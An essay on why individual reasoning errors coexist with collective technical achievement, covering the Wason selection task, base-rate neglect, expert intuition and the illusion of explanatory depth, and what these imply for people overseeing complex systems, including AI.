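# Individual reasoning, collective knowledge and the oversight of complex technical systems

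## The gap between individual reasoning and collective knowledge

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have found that people working alone make systematic errors on many problems of logic, probability and evidence. Yet the same people belong to societies that prove theorems, build reactors and fly airliners safely. Psychologists, philosophers of knowledge and students of organisations have all tried to explain how both can be true. Their explanations bear on how people can supervise technology that none of them fully understands.

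The best-known form of the puzzle is a question that a colleague put to the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross after reading a draft of *Human Inference* (1980), their survey of the errors that experiments had found in everyday judgement. As the philosopher Kornblith reports in *Inductive Inference and Its Natural Ground* (1993), the colleague asked, "If we're so dumb, how come we made it to the moon?" Kornblith thinks the colleague had a point, because anyone who knew people only through these experiments would think them pathetic and lucky to get through the day. He infers that the research gave a one-sided picture of what people can do.

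Nisbett and Ross instead kept their low estimate of everyday judgement. They argued that the people who planned the Moon landing used formal research methods and the rules of scientific inference rather than intuition, and that no one person solved the whole problem. Each specialist knew a great deal about a narrow subject and very little about the one next to it. Away from work, these specialists judged people and purchases much as everyone else does.

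That last remark has some experimental support. *Rethinking Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet, 2012) describes a problem in elementary probability that 89 per cent of people without statistical training got wrong, as did 85 per cent of a group of Stanford graduate students in decision science. The paper compares formal rules of reasoning to a programming language, which people can learn with effort and use for special purposes but do not think in the rest of the time.

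Formal method is probably not the whole explanation, though. In *Scientific Rationality and Human Reasoning* (1992, online 2022), the philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that the mental shortcuts familiar from psychology experiments also played a crucial part in geologists' decisions to accept plate tectonics. She therefore judges the rationality of science by how the whole community fares. Chip Heath, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman, who study decisions in organisations, also emphasise the group. According to Chicago Booth's *Not Beyond Repair*, they answer the Moon question by saying that NASA got to the Moon, not individuals. The programme was large enough to fit that answer, with some 400,000 people working on it according to *The Catholic Difference*, a column in the Catholic newspaper The Boston Pilot.

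The landing is weak evidence that individuals reason well or that they reason badly. It required some minimum ability, since people who could not follow an argument at all could not have learned the formal methods or noticed a colleague's mistake. Above that minimum, the same success was possible with very different levels of individual ability.

The matter is pressing in December 2026 because AI systems now do work that most of the people responsible for them could not do themselves, and so could not check by redoing it. This is true in mathematics and software, among other fields.

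### Competence, achievement and oversight

No single engineer understands a whole airliner. A specialist in turbine blades relies on others to know how the flight-control software behaves, and the programmer who wrote that software does not know how fast a crack grows in the fuselage skin.

*Individual reasoning competence* is how well one person reasons on a task without other people, records or instruments. Suppose the turbine specialist sits in an empty room and estimates how likely it is that a blade which failed an inspection is really defective. How well she does this is her individual competence on that question. Her handbook, simulation software and colleagues do not count towards it, even though she would never do her job without them.

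Philosophers and psychologists often use "competence" in a narrower sense, which Samuels and colleagues take from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. It means the rules of reasoning that a person has internalised. If she has the right rule but misapplies it because she is tired or distracted, she has made an error of performance and her competence is intact. On the most pessimistic reading of the experiments, people lack the right rules for many tasks and use simpler ones that often fail. Samuels and colleagues note that the results alone do not establish this. The difference matters to anyone who depends on the inspection mainly because it changes the remedy. A night's sleep will help a tired inspector but not one who never learned how often the test gives false alarms.

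Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, argues that psychologists who call an inference faulty are comparing it with the principles that experts in that kind of reasoning accept after reflection. Lay people do badly by that standard, which he finds no more surprising than that they would do badly in physics. The standard itself came out of long collective work on logic and statistics. Stich also notes that the inferences modern science and society require are probably very different from those that mattered to prehistoric people. A claim that people reason badly is therefore always relative to a particular task and standard.

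A *collective epistemic achievement* is knowledge or reliable technology that many people, tools and institutions produce together and that no single contributor could have produced alone. Examples include the airliner and the lunar module, which carried astronauts down to the Moon's surface. As many as 7,500 people worked on the lunar module under one director at its manufacturer. The knowledge behind such an achievement can be spread across drawings, test records and the habits of the people who read them, and need not all come together in one place. Some of the contributors may have retired long ago.

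*Oversight* means noticing what a system does, judging whether it is acceptable, and being able to change or stop it. The *overseer* is the person or body that does this. An aviation authority oversees an airliner when it receives fault reports, decides whether the faults make the aircraft unsafe, and can ground it. A mechanic who finds cracks but has no say over whether the aircraft flies is not an overseer in this sense, and neither is a transport minister who could ground the fleet but doesn't receive the fault reports.

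### Why the person in charge does not inherit the group's competence

Discussions of the Moon question often conflate three claims: that individuals reason badly, that groups and tools compensate for this, and that an individual put in charge of the product acquires the group's competence. The experiments on judgement address only the first claim. Participants are tested one at a time, usually on problems a few lines long, so the results do not show what an engineering department can or cannot do.

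Whether groups and tools make up for individual error depends on the group and the tool. Heath, Larrick and Klayman call the practices that do so "cognitive repairs", and most of their examples are modest. People tend to stop looking for the cause of a fault once they have found a plausible one, so workers at Toyota learned to ask "why?" five times. In one example, a machine stopped because an overload had blown a fuse. The overload came from a bearing that was badly lubricated because a pump was not working, so replacing the fuse would not have kept the machine running for long. At the tyre maker Bridgestone, a dozen people from different parts of a factory spent four hours watching others work with a new machine and listed 63 potential dangers. That figure is only suggestive, because nobody reports how many dangers one experienced inspector would have listed, or how many of the 63 were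 real. Klayman warns that organisations often make problems much worse when they intervene.

Even if the repairs work and the group builds a safe airliner, the director of the company or the minister responsible for aviation may not be able to tell whether it is safe. The group's competence lies largely in its arrangements for who tests whose work, which records pass between departments, and what happens when a measurement comes out wrong. Being appointed to lead the organisation does not give someone that competence. The appointee receives summaries and has to judge them with whatever individual competence he or she has for that task.

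An organisation can contain the correct answer to a question without its director being able to identify it. In an invented example, two teams of specialists disagree about whether a crack at the root of a wing is dangerous, and one team is right. A director who cannot tell which analysis is better, and who in effect tosses a coin, will choose correctly half the time. Siding with the more confident team may not help much. In the experiments that Samuels and colleagues review, people who said they were completely certain of their answers to fairly hard questions were right about 80 per cent of the time.

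The repairs do not automatically carry over to the director's problem. Chicago Booth reports that the most successful ones are often specific to a trade and developed by the people who do the work. Wall Street traders warn each other against mistaking a rising market for their own cleverness. Traders recall this warning easily because their work reminds them of it, but it is little use to a shop manager. Similarly, a routine that helps engineers find the cause of a pump failure was not designed to help a director decide which department's report to believe. Someone would have to develop a separate practice for that decision.

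Directors and ministers do not work alone. They have advisers, inspectors and procedures, and a well-staffed aviation authority may judge an airliner better than any of its employees could alone. That competence belongs to the authority's arrangements for oversight, which people had to build separately from the arrangements for designing aircraft. Good engineering at the manufacturer is therefore no evidence that such oversight exists, and where it does exist, it may be much weaker than the arrangements for design.

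The cognitive scientists Steven Sloman and Philip Fernbach, in The Psychologist, credit the Moon landing to the human ability to share knowledge across a community. They add that people who live with this division of labour lose track of who knows what, and tend to mistake other people's knowledge for their own. Someone who has spent years among aircraft engineers, sat through their presentations and signed their documents may feel that he understands the aircraft when he may only know which engineers to ask about it.

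### Producing, checking and trusting

Knowing whom to consult is useful, and it is a different skill from doing the work or checking it. An overseer seldom needs to be able to produce the result. Aviation regulators, for example, do not need to be able to design an airliner alone.

Checking a result can be far easier than producing it. Designing a wing takes years and a knowledge of aerodynamics, materials and manufacture. To test its strength, engineers fix it in a rig and pull it upwards with more force than it should ever experience in flight, and an observer with none of that knowledge can see whether it breaks. Checking is not always so easy. A programmer may write control software in a week that others could test for a year without covering every combination of inputs it will receive in service. The lunar module was also difficult to test fully. To leave the Moon, its upper half had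 to fire explosive bolts, cut the cables joining it to the lower half and ignite its engine, all at once. Engineers could test each of these steps on Earth, but they could not rehearse the lift-off in the conditions the crew would face.

Who does the checking also matters. When Motorola, the electronics company, set up teams to evaluate new products, it barred employees who had served on a team for a similar product, so that the new team would reach its own conclusions. Those veterans then reviewed the new team's work, which gave the company a second view that had not shaped the first. The drawback, according to Chicago Booth, is that fewer people are available for each team.

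An overseer who can neither produce nor check the reasoning behind a claim can only decide whom to believe. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means relying on others for a belief when one does not have the evidence or could not assess it. Such reliance can be reasonable, as Stich's example of regression to the mean shows. This is the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Many educated people find inferences based on it counter-intuitive, and sensible ones give up their intuition when they learn that experts in statistics endorse the principle. They may never work through the proof, but they still have to judge who the experts are. That judgement rests on other evidence, such as whether these people have been right before, whether others have tested their work independently, and whether they would lose by admitting a fault.

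The Apollo programme relied a good deal on trust. Its engineers told Smithsonian Magazine that if someone's part was supposed to work by a certain date, colleagues assumed that it would, and for many years the project had little extra double-checking. One of them, Gerry Griffin, recalled that people of the lowest rank could speak up, which would have let them raise doubts. These recollections come from a project that succeeded, and engineers on failed projects might describe similar habits.

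The Apollo landings show how trust in another team's work can conceal an error. The lunar module's computer had to allow for a short delay between its command to the descent engine and the engine's response. The programmers took the length of that delay from an interface control document, in which one team tells another how its equipment behaves. According to one of the programmers, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *AI and space travel*, the document gave 0.3 seconds, and the software on Apollo 11 and Apollo 12 compensated for 0.2. But the engine had improved and nobody had updated the document. The true delay was about 0.075 seconds, and both missions landed with a barely stable throttle.

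This mistake could have happened without anyone reasoning badly. One team made a better engine, and another wrote software that suited the engine as documented. Checking the software against the document would have made matters worse, because a conscientious reviewer would have asked why it compensated for only 0.2 seconds when the document gave 0.3. The programmer calculated that compensating for 0.3 seconds would have made the oscillations grow until the engine swung rapidly between its lowest and highest thrust. Someone had to go back and time the engine to find the mistake.

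## What unaided individuals reason about well and badly

The lunar module's programmers were working from an out-of-date figure. Psychologists, by contrast, have mostly studied people working alone who have been given every fact they need. On some problems, most people still get the answer wrong.

### Wason's four cards

The best-known of these problems is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible faces are A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants are asked which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

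The answer is the A and the 7, because only a card that pairs a vowel with an odd number can break the rule. The A may have an odd number behind it, and the 7 may have a vowel. The K cannot break the rule, which is only about vowels. The 4 cannot break it either, since a vowel behind it would fit the rule and a consonant would be irrelevant.

Most people choose the A and the 4, or the A alone. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* reports that about 45 per cent give the first answer, about 35 per cent the second, and about 4 per cent the correct one. The rule allows even-numbered cards to have consonants on the back, but the 4 is tempting because the rule mentions even numbers and a vowel behind it would look like support.

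Success rates for people working alone vary with the wording of the task and with which participants researchers count. In a version Stich describes, which used partly masked cards, only five of 128 university students solved the task. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments and put the rate at 19 per cent for abstract rules like Wason's, but they counted only participants who gave one of four standard answers. In one experiment, 20 of 351 participants chose the right pair of cards, which is 6 per cent of all participants and 9 per cent of those who gave a standard answer. About 10 per cent is a reasonable round figure for individuals, though groups that discuss the task do far better.

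The mistakes follow a pattern. For each real experiment, Ragni and colleagues simulated 10,000 in which people decided about each card separately, and the real combinations of cards were more predictable than the simulated ones. They then compared the two theories precise enough to predict how often people choose each combination. The theory that fit better was one that Johnson-Laird, a co-author of the study, had published with Wason in 1970. In this theory, people start with the cards that the rule mentions and look for others that could confirm it, and only those who fully grasp the importance of refutation pick the A and the 7.

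Some people hold on to the mistake even after seeing the evidence against it. In the masked version, experimenters uncovered a card that a participant had called unnecessary, and it showed that the rule was false. Stich reports that many participants agreed the card showed this but still insisted that they had not needed to see it.

People do much better when the rule is about what someone is allowed to do. Suppose that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and that each card represents a customer, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The cards to turn are the one showing beer and the one showing an under-age customer. Samuels and colleagues report that about 75 per cent of college students solve a problem of this kind, compared with 25 per cent for the abstract version. Familiarity explains only part of the gain. In the pooled experiments, 29 per cent succeeded with rules about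 everyday matters, such as which transport someone takes to which town, and 64 per cent succeeded with rules about permission and duty.

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby attribute this to an evolved ability to detect cheats. They found a substantial improvement in all 16 experiments whose rules required people to give something up or meet a condition to get a benefit, but in only 3 of 19 with other realistic rules. However, the question also differs between the two versions of the task. Participants in the beer problem look for people who may be breaking a rule that they take as given, while those in the card problem have to find out whether the rule is true. *A cheater-detection module?*, a paper critical of the evolutionary interpretation, draws the same contrast. If this difference accounts for much of the improvement, an inspector should find it easier to look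 for units that might be over a safety limit than to test a claim that all units of a certain type are safe.

### What an alarm is worth

The card problem can be answered with certainty, but overseers usually have to judge probabilities. Suppose 1 in 1,000 units from a factory is faulty. An automatic test catches every faulty unit but also gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of the sound ones. If the alarm goes off for a unit, how likely is that unit to be faulty?

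Out of 100,000 units, 100 are faulty and 99,900 are sound. The test gives an alarm for all 100 faulty units and for 5 per cent of the sound ones, which is 4,995. That makes 5,095 alarms, of which 100 are genuine. The chance that any one alarm is genuine is therefore 100 divided by 5,095, or about 2 per cent. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

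P(fault | alarm) = (1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.02

The alarm still raises the probability of a fault about twentyfold, but the probability was so low to begin with that a fault remains unlikely. The starting probability of 1 in 1,000 is the base rate, and psychologists call the habit of ignoring it base-rate neglect.

In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Grayboys asked staff and fourth-year students at Harvard Medical School a question about a disease, using the same numbers. Samuels and colleagues report that only 18 per cent gave an answer close to the correct 2 per cent, while 45 per cent said 95 per cent. Those who said 95 per cent had probably subtracted the false alarm rate from 100, which gives the chance that a healthy person tests negative. The question left out how many sick people the test would detect, so respondents had to assume that it detected them all. That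 doesn't excuse the answer of 95 per cent, because if the test missed some cases, the correct figure would be even lower than 2 per cent.

Doctors still find such problems hard. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight of them to 30 physicians and 56 students. Depending on the problem, between 65 and 93 per cent of the answers were wrong, and physicians did not score significantly higher than students on a measure that combined accuracy with confidence. Specialists and senior physicians did better than junior ones, but the groups had only 19 and 11 people. Errors also occur outside puzzles with stated percentages. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* reports that practitioners overestimated the probability of disease in common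 primary-care scenarios, even before any test result came in.

The meaning of a positive test result depends on how common the infection is among the people tested. Hefter and colleagues cite an example from Germany's public health institute of a rapid COVID-19 test that detected 80 per cent of infections and gave false alarms for 2 per cent of healthy people. A positive result was right 2 per cent of the time when 5 people in 10,000 had the virus, but almost 82 per cent of the time when 1,000 in 10,000 had it.

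People are much better at judging how likely something is, given some evidence, when they see counts instead of percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 students 15 problems of this type. In the percentage version of a problem about breast cancer screening, 1 per cent of women have cancer, 80 per cent of those test positive, and so do 9.6 per cent of the others. In the count version, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer and 8 of those 10 test positive, as do 95 of the 990 without cancer. The chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer is therefore 8 out of 8 + 95, or about 8 per cent. Across all the problems, the students reasoned correctly 16 per cent of the time with percentages and 46 per cent of the time with counts.

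The arithmetic is simpler with counts, which psychologists call natural frequencies. The 8 and the 95 already include the base rate, so the calculation takes only one addition and one division. Calling a percentage a frequency does not help. When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 other students the same kind of information as "relative frequencies", still in percentages, the students did no better than with probabilities.

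Natural frequencies also help people with medical training. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students were correct 7 per cent of the time with probabilities and 45 per cent with natural frequencies. In an experiment by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), physicians given natural frequencies answered correctly 46 per cent of the time.

The average gain is smaller than these results suggest. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which the share of people who solved the problems rose from 4 per cent to 24 per cent. In their own experiment, many participants who received counts converted them back into percentages, which they knew from school, and then went wrong in the harder calculation. A control room that displays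 "about 2 in every 100 of these alarms are genuine" avoids the problem, because the operator only has to read the result of a calculation someone else has done.

### What the errors show about people

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who ran many of the early experiments on base rates, concluded in 1972 that man is "not Bayesian at all", a remark that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage quote and dispute. In one of their experiments, Kahneman and Tversky told half the participants that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told the other half the reverse. One sketch, of a man called Dick, contained nothing to suggest either profession. The median estimate that Dick was an engineer was 50 per cent in both groups. When participants had no sketch, they correctly answered 30 or 70 per cent, so they could use base rates but neglected them when given a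 useless description.

Kahneman and Tversky explained such answers by heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard question with an easier one. For example, people judge how much someone resembles an engineer instead of working out how probable it is that he is one. In 1974 Kahneman and Tversky wrote that heuristics are usually "quite useful" but sometimes cause "severe and systematic errors" (quoted in Kahneman and Klein, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, 2009). Other researchers took the more pessimistic view that people lack the right rules.

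The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show that people reason by incorrect rules. Stich sets out this argument before rejecting it. According to Cohen, a standard of good reasoning rests on people's untutored intuitions about particular inferences. Philosophers look for the simplest principles that fit most of those intuitions. A psychologist describing the rules in people's heads would use the same intuitions in the same way, and so would arrive at the same principles. Cohen concluded that the rules people have internalised must be correct. He accepted that people make mistakes, but he attributed all of them to failures in applying the rules, such as lapses of attention or memory.

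Stich objects that people may well have internalised different rules. If one person's rules allow for regression to the mean and another's do not, Cohen's method produces two standards and no way of choosing between them. Letting the majority decide would probably make it correct to ignore regression, since most people seem to do so. Cohen's account also fits poorly with the participants who were paying attention, saw the card that refuted the rule and still insisted that they had not needed it.

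Gigerenzer objects to the design of the experiments. A pocket calculator gives nonsense if someone enters binary numbers, but it can still multiply. He argues that people learned about the world by counting events as they met them, so a problem in percentages tests them in a notation their minds do not use. He also holds that a heuristic can be sensible in the surroundings it suits. Some of his students estimated the answer by dividing the genuine alarms by the false ones instead of by all the alarms. This shortcut is almost exact when genuine alarms are rare, and the students mostly used it in those cases. Of the 20 answers they reached this way, 17 met the strict criterion for accuracy.

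Counting does not always help, though. In an experiment by Gluck and Bower that Samuels and colleagues describe, participants diagnosed 250 patients one after another with one of two diseases, learning the right answer each time. One disease was three times as common as the other, yet participants largely treated the two as equally likely. Heuristics can also persist where they no longer work. Stich's example is a toad that learns in one trial to avoid a noxious millipede but keeps swallowing metal pellets rolled past it until it can barely move. Similarly, a rule of thumb that served an engineer well on older machines may fail on a new one without warning.

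The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West studied who gets the answers right. If the errors were random lapses, people who failed one problem should be no more likely than others to fail the next. Stanovich and West found that success on one problem often went with success on others, and that students with higher scores on tests of cognitive ability more often gave the standard answer on several of them, including the abstract selection task. They took this as evidence against Cohen and against the view that the standard answers are the wrong ones to expect. Among the participants studied by Hefter and colleagues, those who did better on the diagnostic problems also tended to be better at rejecting a tempting first answer. One question on the usual test of this ability is how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball.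 The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. About half the students at universities such as MIT, Princeton and Harvard get it wrong.

The two camps disagree less than their dispute suggests. According to Samuels and colleagues, both accept that people have some ability to reason soundly about probability, and that presenting frequencies clearly can bring it out. Cohen is the exception, because his argument does not depend on any experimental result.

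### When experts can trust their judgement

In some occupations, years of practice produce remarkable judgement. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how professionals decide under pressure, found that fire commanders usually considered only one course of action. They imagined carrying it out and acted on it if they saw no flaw. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests were positive. At first they could not explain how, but when researchers questioned them about particular cases, they identified a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

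Kahneman had spent much of his career studying intuitions that fail, and he and Klein expected to disagree when they compared their evidence, but they agreed on most points. They argue that intuition like the nurses' is recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a familiar pattern, much as one notices that a friend looks tired. They conclude that such intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn them. Learning takes many cases and good feedback, ideally rapid, so that the person can still connect the outcome with the judgement. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise in decision making emerges only under conditions they can specify.

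An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker players lose many hands that they played well, but the odds are stable, so skill shows over time. Feedback can be worse than useless, however, when the expert's own actions produce it. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

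One person can meet the conditions for reliable judgement in some tasks but not in others. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Auditors may be good at checking sums owed to a company and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think this is true of most professionals, so a job title is poor evidence that someone's judgement is reliable on a particular question.

Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, based on some fifteen years of work, shows what can happen when the conditions are not met. His highly educated and experienced experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein infer that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to predict. Another possible explanation is that people who forecast events many years ahead get too little feedback in a career to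 learn the cues, even if cues exist. The finding does not rule out useful forecasts over shorter periods, and teams have since done well at these.

Experts can't easily tell by introspection when they lack skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. Confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, so several weak reports that repeat one another can make people surer than a single good one.

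Professionals also disagree more than they realise. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test at an insurance company in which underwriters independently set premiums for the same cases. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the median difference was 55 per cent. An organisation can run such a test without knowing the right answer, because two people who give very different figures for the same case cannot both be right. The test is therefore useful where outcomes are slow to appear. Agreement is less informative, since everyone may have made the same mistake.

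### Overseeing a new system whose failures are rare and late

A hypothetical reviewer approves the actions of a new automated system. She examines 50 cases a day, and one case in 10,000 contains a serious failure, so on average she will see one every 200 working days, or about once a year. If the damage takes months to appear, she may never learn which case caused it. Nearly all her approvals will seem correct, including approvals of failures that have not yet come to light. After several years she will be experienced and probably confident, but she will have had almost no practice at the most important part of her job, recognizing serious failures.

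Both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition are in doubt here. There may be reliable signs of an approaching failure, but nobody has seen enough failures to know. If the manufacturer changes the system every few months, the signs an overseer has learned may stop being reliable. Firefighters are among the best examples of skilled intuition, but they are in the same position when they enter a skyscraper whose structural supports have lost their heat shielding in a way nobody expected.

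Inspectors can still develop good judgement in other parts of the job. They can learn to sort routine alarms, provided that someone opens each unit promptly and tells them what was inside. With the figures used earlier, an inspector who handles 50 alarms a week would see about one genuine fault a week, which is enough to start learning how genuine faults differ from false alarms. Inspectors can also learn to judge work that someone can test the same day, such as whether a repaired pump holds its pressure or whether a program gives the right total on a known set of accounts.

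An overseer can also learn what normal operation looks like, because there are many examples of it, and notice departures from it. Klein regards the ability to recognise an unfamiliar situation as part of genuine expertise. With this ability, the overseer can judge when to stop and ask for help, but it does not help them identify what has gone wrong or detect a failure that looks normal.

Training with planted faults can supply some of the missing practice, just as fire commanders draw on simulated fires as well as real ones. The training works only to the extent that the planted faults resemble real ones. This is hard to guarantee for a system that has not yet failed in service, because trainers can plant only the faults they have thought of.

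Intuition is least useful for estimating the probability of an accident that has never happened. Such accidents often require several things to go wrong in sequence. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in 1,000. Stich describes experiments in which people judged a whole sequence of events to be more probable than its least likely step, which is impossible. An engineer who makes correct judgments about pumps every week may feel just as sure when estimating the probability of such an accident, although that weekly practice hasn't trained them to do it.

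## Why people overestimate how well they understand machines

Most people overestimate how well they understand machines. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale University, used the term *illusion of explanatory depth* for people's belief that they understand how something works in more detail than they can explain. When an engineer feels sure about a kind of accident she has never seen, she is judging her own understanding as well as the machine. Overseers constantly make such judgments, and use them to decide whether to approve something alone or call a specialist.

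### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil began by teaching participants to rate their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7. The training included examples of poor, middling and thorough explanations of a crossbow, as Wilson describes in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, including a zip and a can opener. Next they explained step by step how four of the items worked, showing how each step caused the next, and rated their understanding of those four again. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes two further steps, in which participants answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's explanation before giving a final rating.

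Cook's *You Do Not Think Alone* reports that people's first ratings of their own understanding averaged around the middle of the scale and fell after they tried to write an explanation. The original experiment had only 16 Yale students, according to the encyclopedia article *Illusion of explanatory depth*. Researchers have since found the effect in children, experts and novices, and in samples of several hundred people.

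Rozenblit and Keil found that people's ratings of other kinds of knowledge, including film plots, facts such as national capitals, and procedures such as cooking pasta, fell little or not at all. If people simply overrated themselves on everything, these ratings should have dropped too. Film plots may be a weaker exception than they first seemed, since *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (Meyers, 2024) found the illusion for familiar ones, though still not for common procedures.

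People probably overestimate their understanding of machines more than their knowledge of facts or procedures because it is harder to check. Someone who claims to know the capital of Peru can tell at once whether a name comes to mind, and someone who claims to know how to cook pasta can test that by cooking it. Few people ever have to explain how a zip works, so they rarely test whether they can. It is also hard to tell when an explanation is complete, because for each moving part one can ask what moves it.

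Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake what they can see on a device for what they know about it. The handles and cutting wheel of a can opener are visible, so its owner feels familiar with the whole device and overlooks its hidden parts. People may also confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" That person wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. An operator who can start, adjust and stop a turbine may mistake this useful knowledge for knowing why the turbine vibrates.

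Scientific training may not remove the problem. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes lay explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and notes recent views that scientists' explanations may not be so different.

### Counting other people's knowledge as one's own

Sloman and Fernbach suggest that people may also overestimate their understanding because they mistake others' knowledge for their own. Sloman and his colleague Nathaniel Rabb tested this idea in four online experiments with invented phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system that rained helium. Participants read a short description that gave no explanation of the phenomenon. Some descriptions added that scientists understood it, and others that scientists did not.

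In the first experiment described in Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016), 69 people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon at an average of 2.42 out of 7 when scientists understood it and 1.79 when scientists did not. In the second, with 106 people, the averages were 1.93 and 1.63. In a third version, in which scientists understood the phenomenon but had to keep it secret, the average was 1.77. The journal abstract, *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, concludes that other people's understanding increases our sense of our own only when we think we could get the explanation.

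In a third experiment, with 244 people, Sloman and Rabb tested whether participants were rating how understandable the phenomenon was. They described some phenomena as easy to understand and others as hard, and this made no difference to the effect. In the fourth, 257 people read even shorter descriptions and a reminder that a description is not an explanation. The gap narrowed to 2.10 against 1.90 but did not disappear.

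Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture* (Fullerton, Sloman and Chan) reports it in China. In *You Understand, So I Understand*, Jones and Haga (2025) repeated the experiment with 291 people and then staged a mock court hearing for 396. When the expert witness understood the science, participants thought they understood it better themselves, found the witness more credible and gave the testimony more weight.

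The ratings were low, and the differences between them were small. Most participants knew that they did not understand the glowing rock, and a shift of 0.2 to 0.6 of a point is probably too small to be the main reason why people place themselves in the middle of the scale for zips and toilets. The finding about access still matters to organisations, because people seem most likely to feel that they understand something because others do when they can ask those others about it, as an overseer can when specialists work nearby.

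Being in charge does not seem to make the illusion of explanatory depth much worse. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports three studies, with 607 participants in total, that either gave people a sense of power or measured how powerful they felt. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion.

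### Explaining a zip and doubting one's knowledge of snow

The original interpretation was that people who try to explain a device discover gaps in their knowledge of that particular device. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* by asking 240 people to rate how well they understood six devices, explain one of them and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for all six devices, including the five that participants had not explained. In a later experiment with 264 people, trying to explain a device such as a zip also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated topics, including earthquakes, the formation of snow and the effects of trade with China.

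Meyers and colleagues' second experiment, with 327 people, also included a comparison that many earlier studies lacked, in which some participants copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings fell too, about half as much as the ratings of people who wrote explanations, so part of the classic result comes from rating the same thing twice. The copiers' ratings fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings are spread, so even the fall among people who wrote explanations was modest.

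Wilson raises regression to the mean as another possible explanation, since unusually high first ratings would tend to fall the second time. But unusually low ratings would tend to rise, so regression alone should leave the average about the same, unless the experimenters had chosen items that people rated highly.

The spread to unrelated topics is harder to reconcile with the original account. Participants who explained a speedometer in the third experiment then rated their understanding of speedometers slightly higher, but lowered their ratings of everything else. Meyers and colleagues suggest that people may hold a separate illusion about each topic and generalise from one failure to the rest, or that they may have a single general overconfidence that any difficult explanation reduces. In a later thesis, Meyers favours a combination of a specific and a general effect. Ratings of the items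 people had explained fell further when the explanation was poor compared with what they had claimed to know, but ratings of the other items showed no such relationship.

Wilson objects that rating all six items on one page encouraged participants to compare them. In Wilson's experiment, participants explained six of twelve devices, and their ratings fell further for the devices they had not explained than for those they had. A fall in someone's rating is therefore a poor measure of how much they had overestimated their understanding of that device, and may mostly reflect a general loss of confidence.

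### Fluent answers from AI

A chatbot can explain almost anything clearly in seconds, and its user may mistake the clarity of the explanation for their own understanding. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In the first study, participants scored about 3 points above the norm but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. People also overrate themselves without AI, so AI explains at most part of this gap. Weak performers usually overrate themselves most, but this pattern faded or disappeared with AI, which suggests that being good at the task protected people from overconfidence less than usual.

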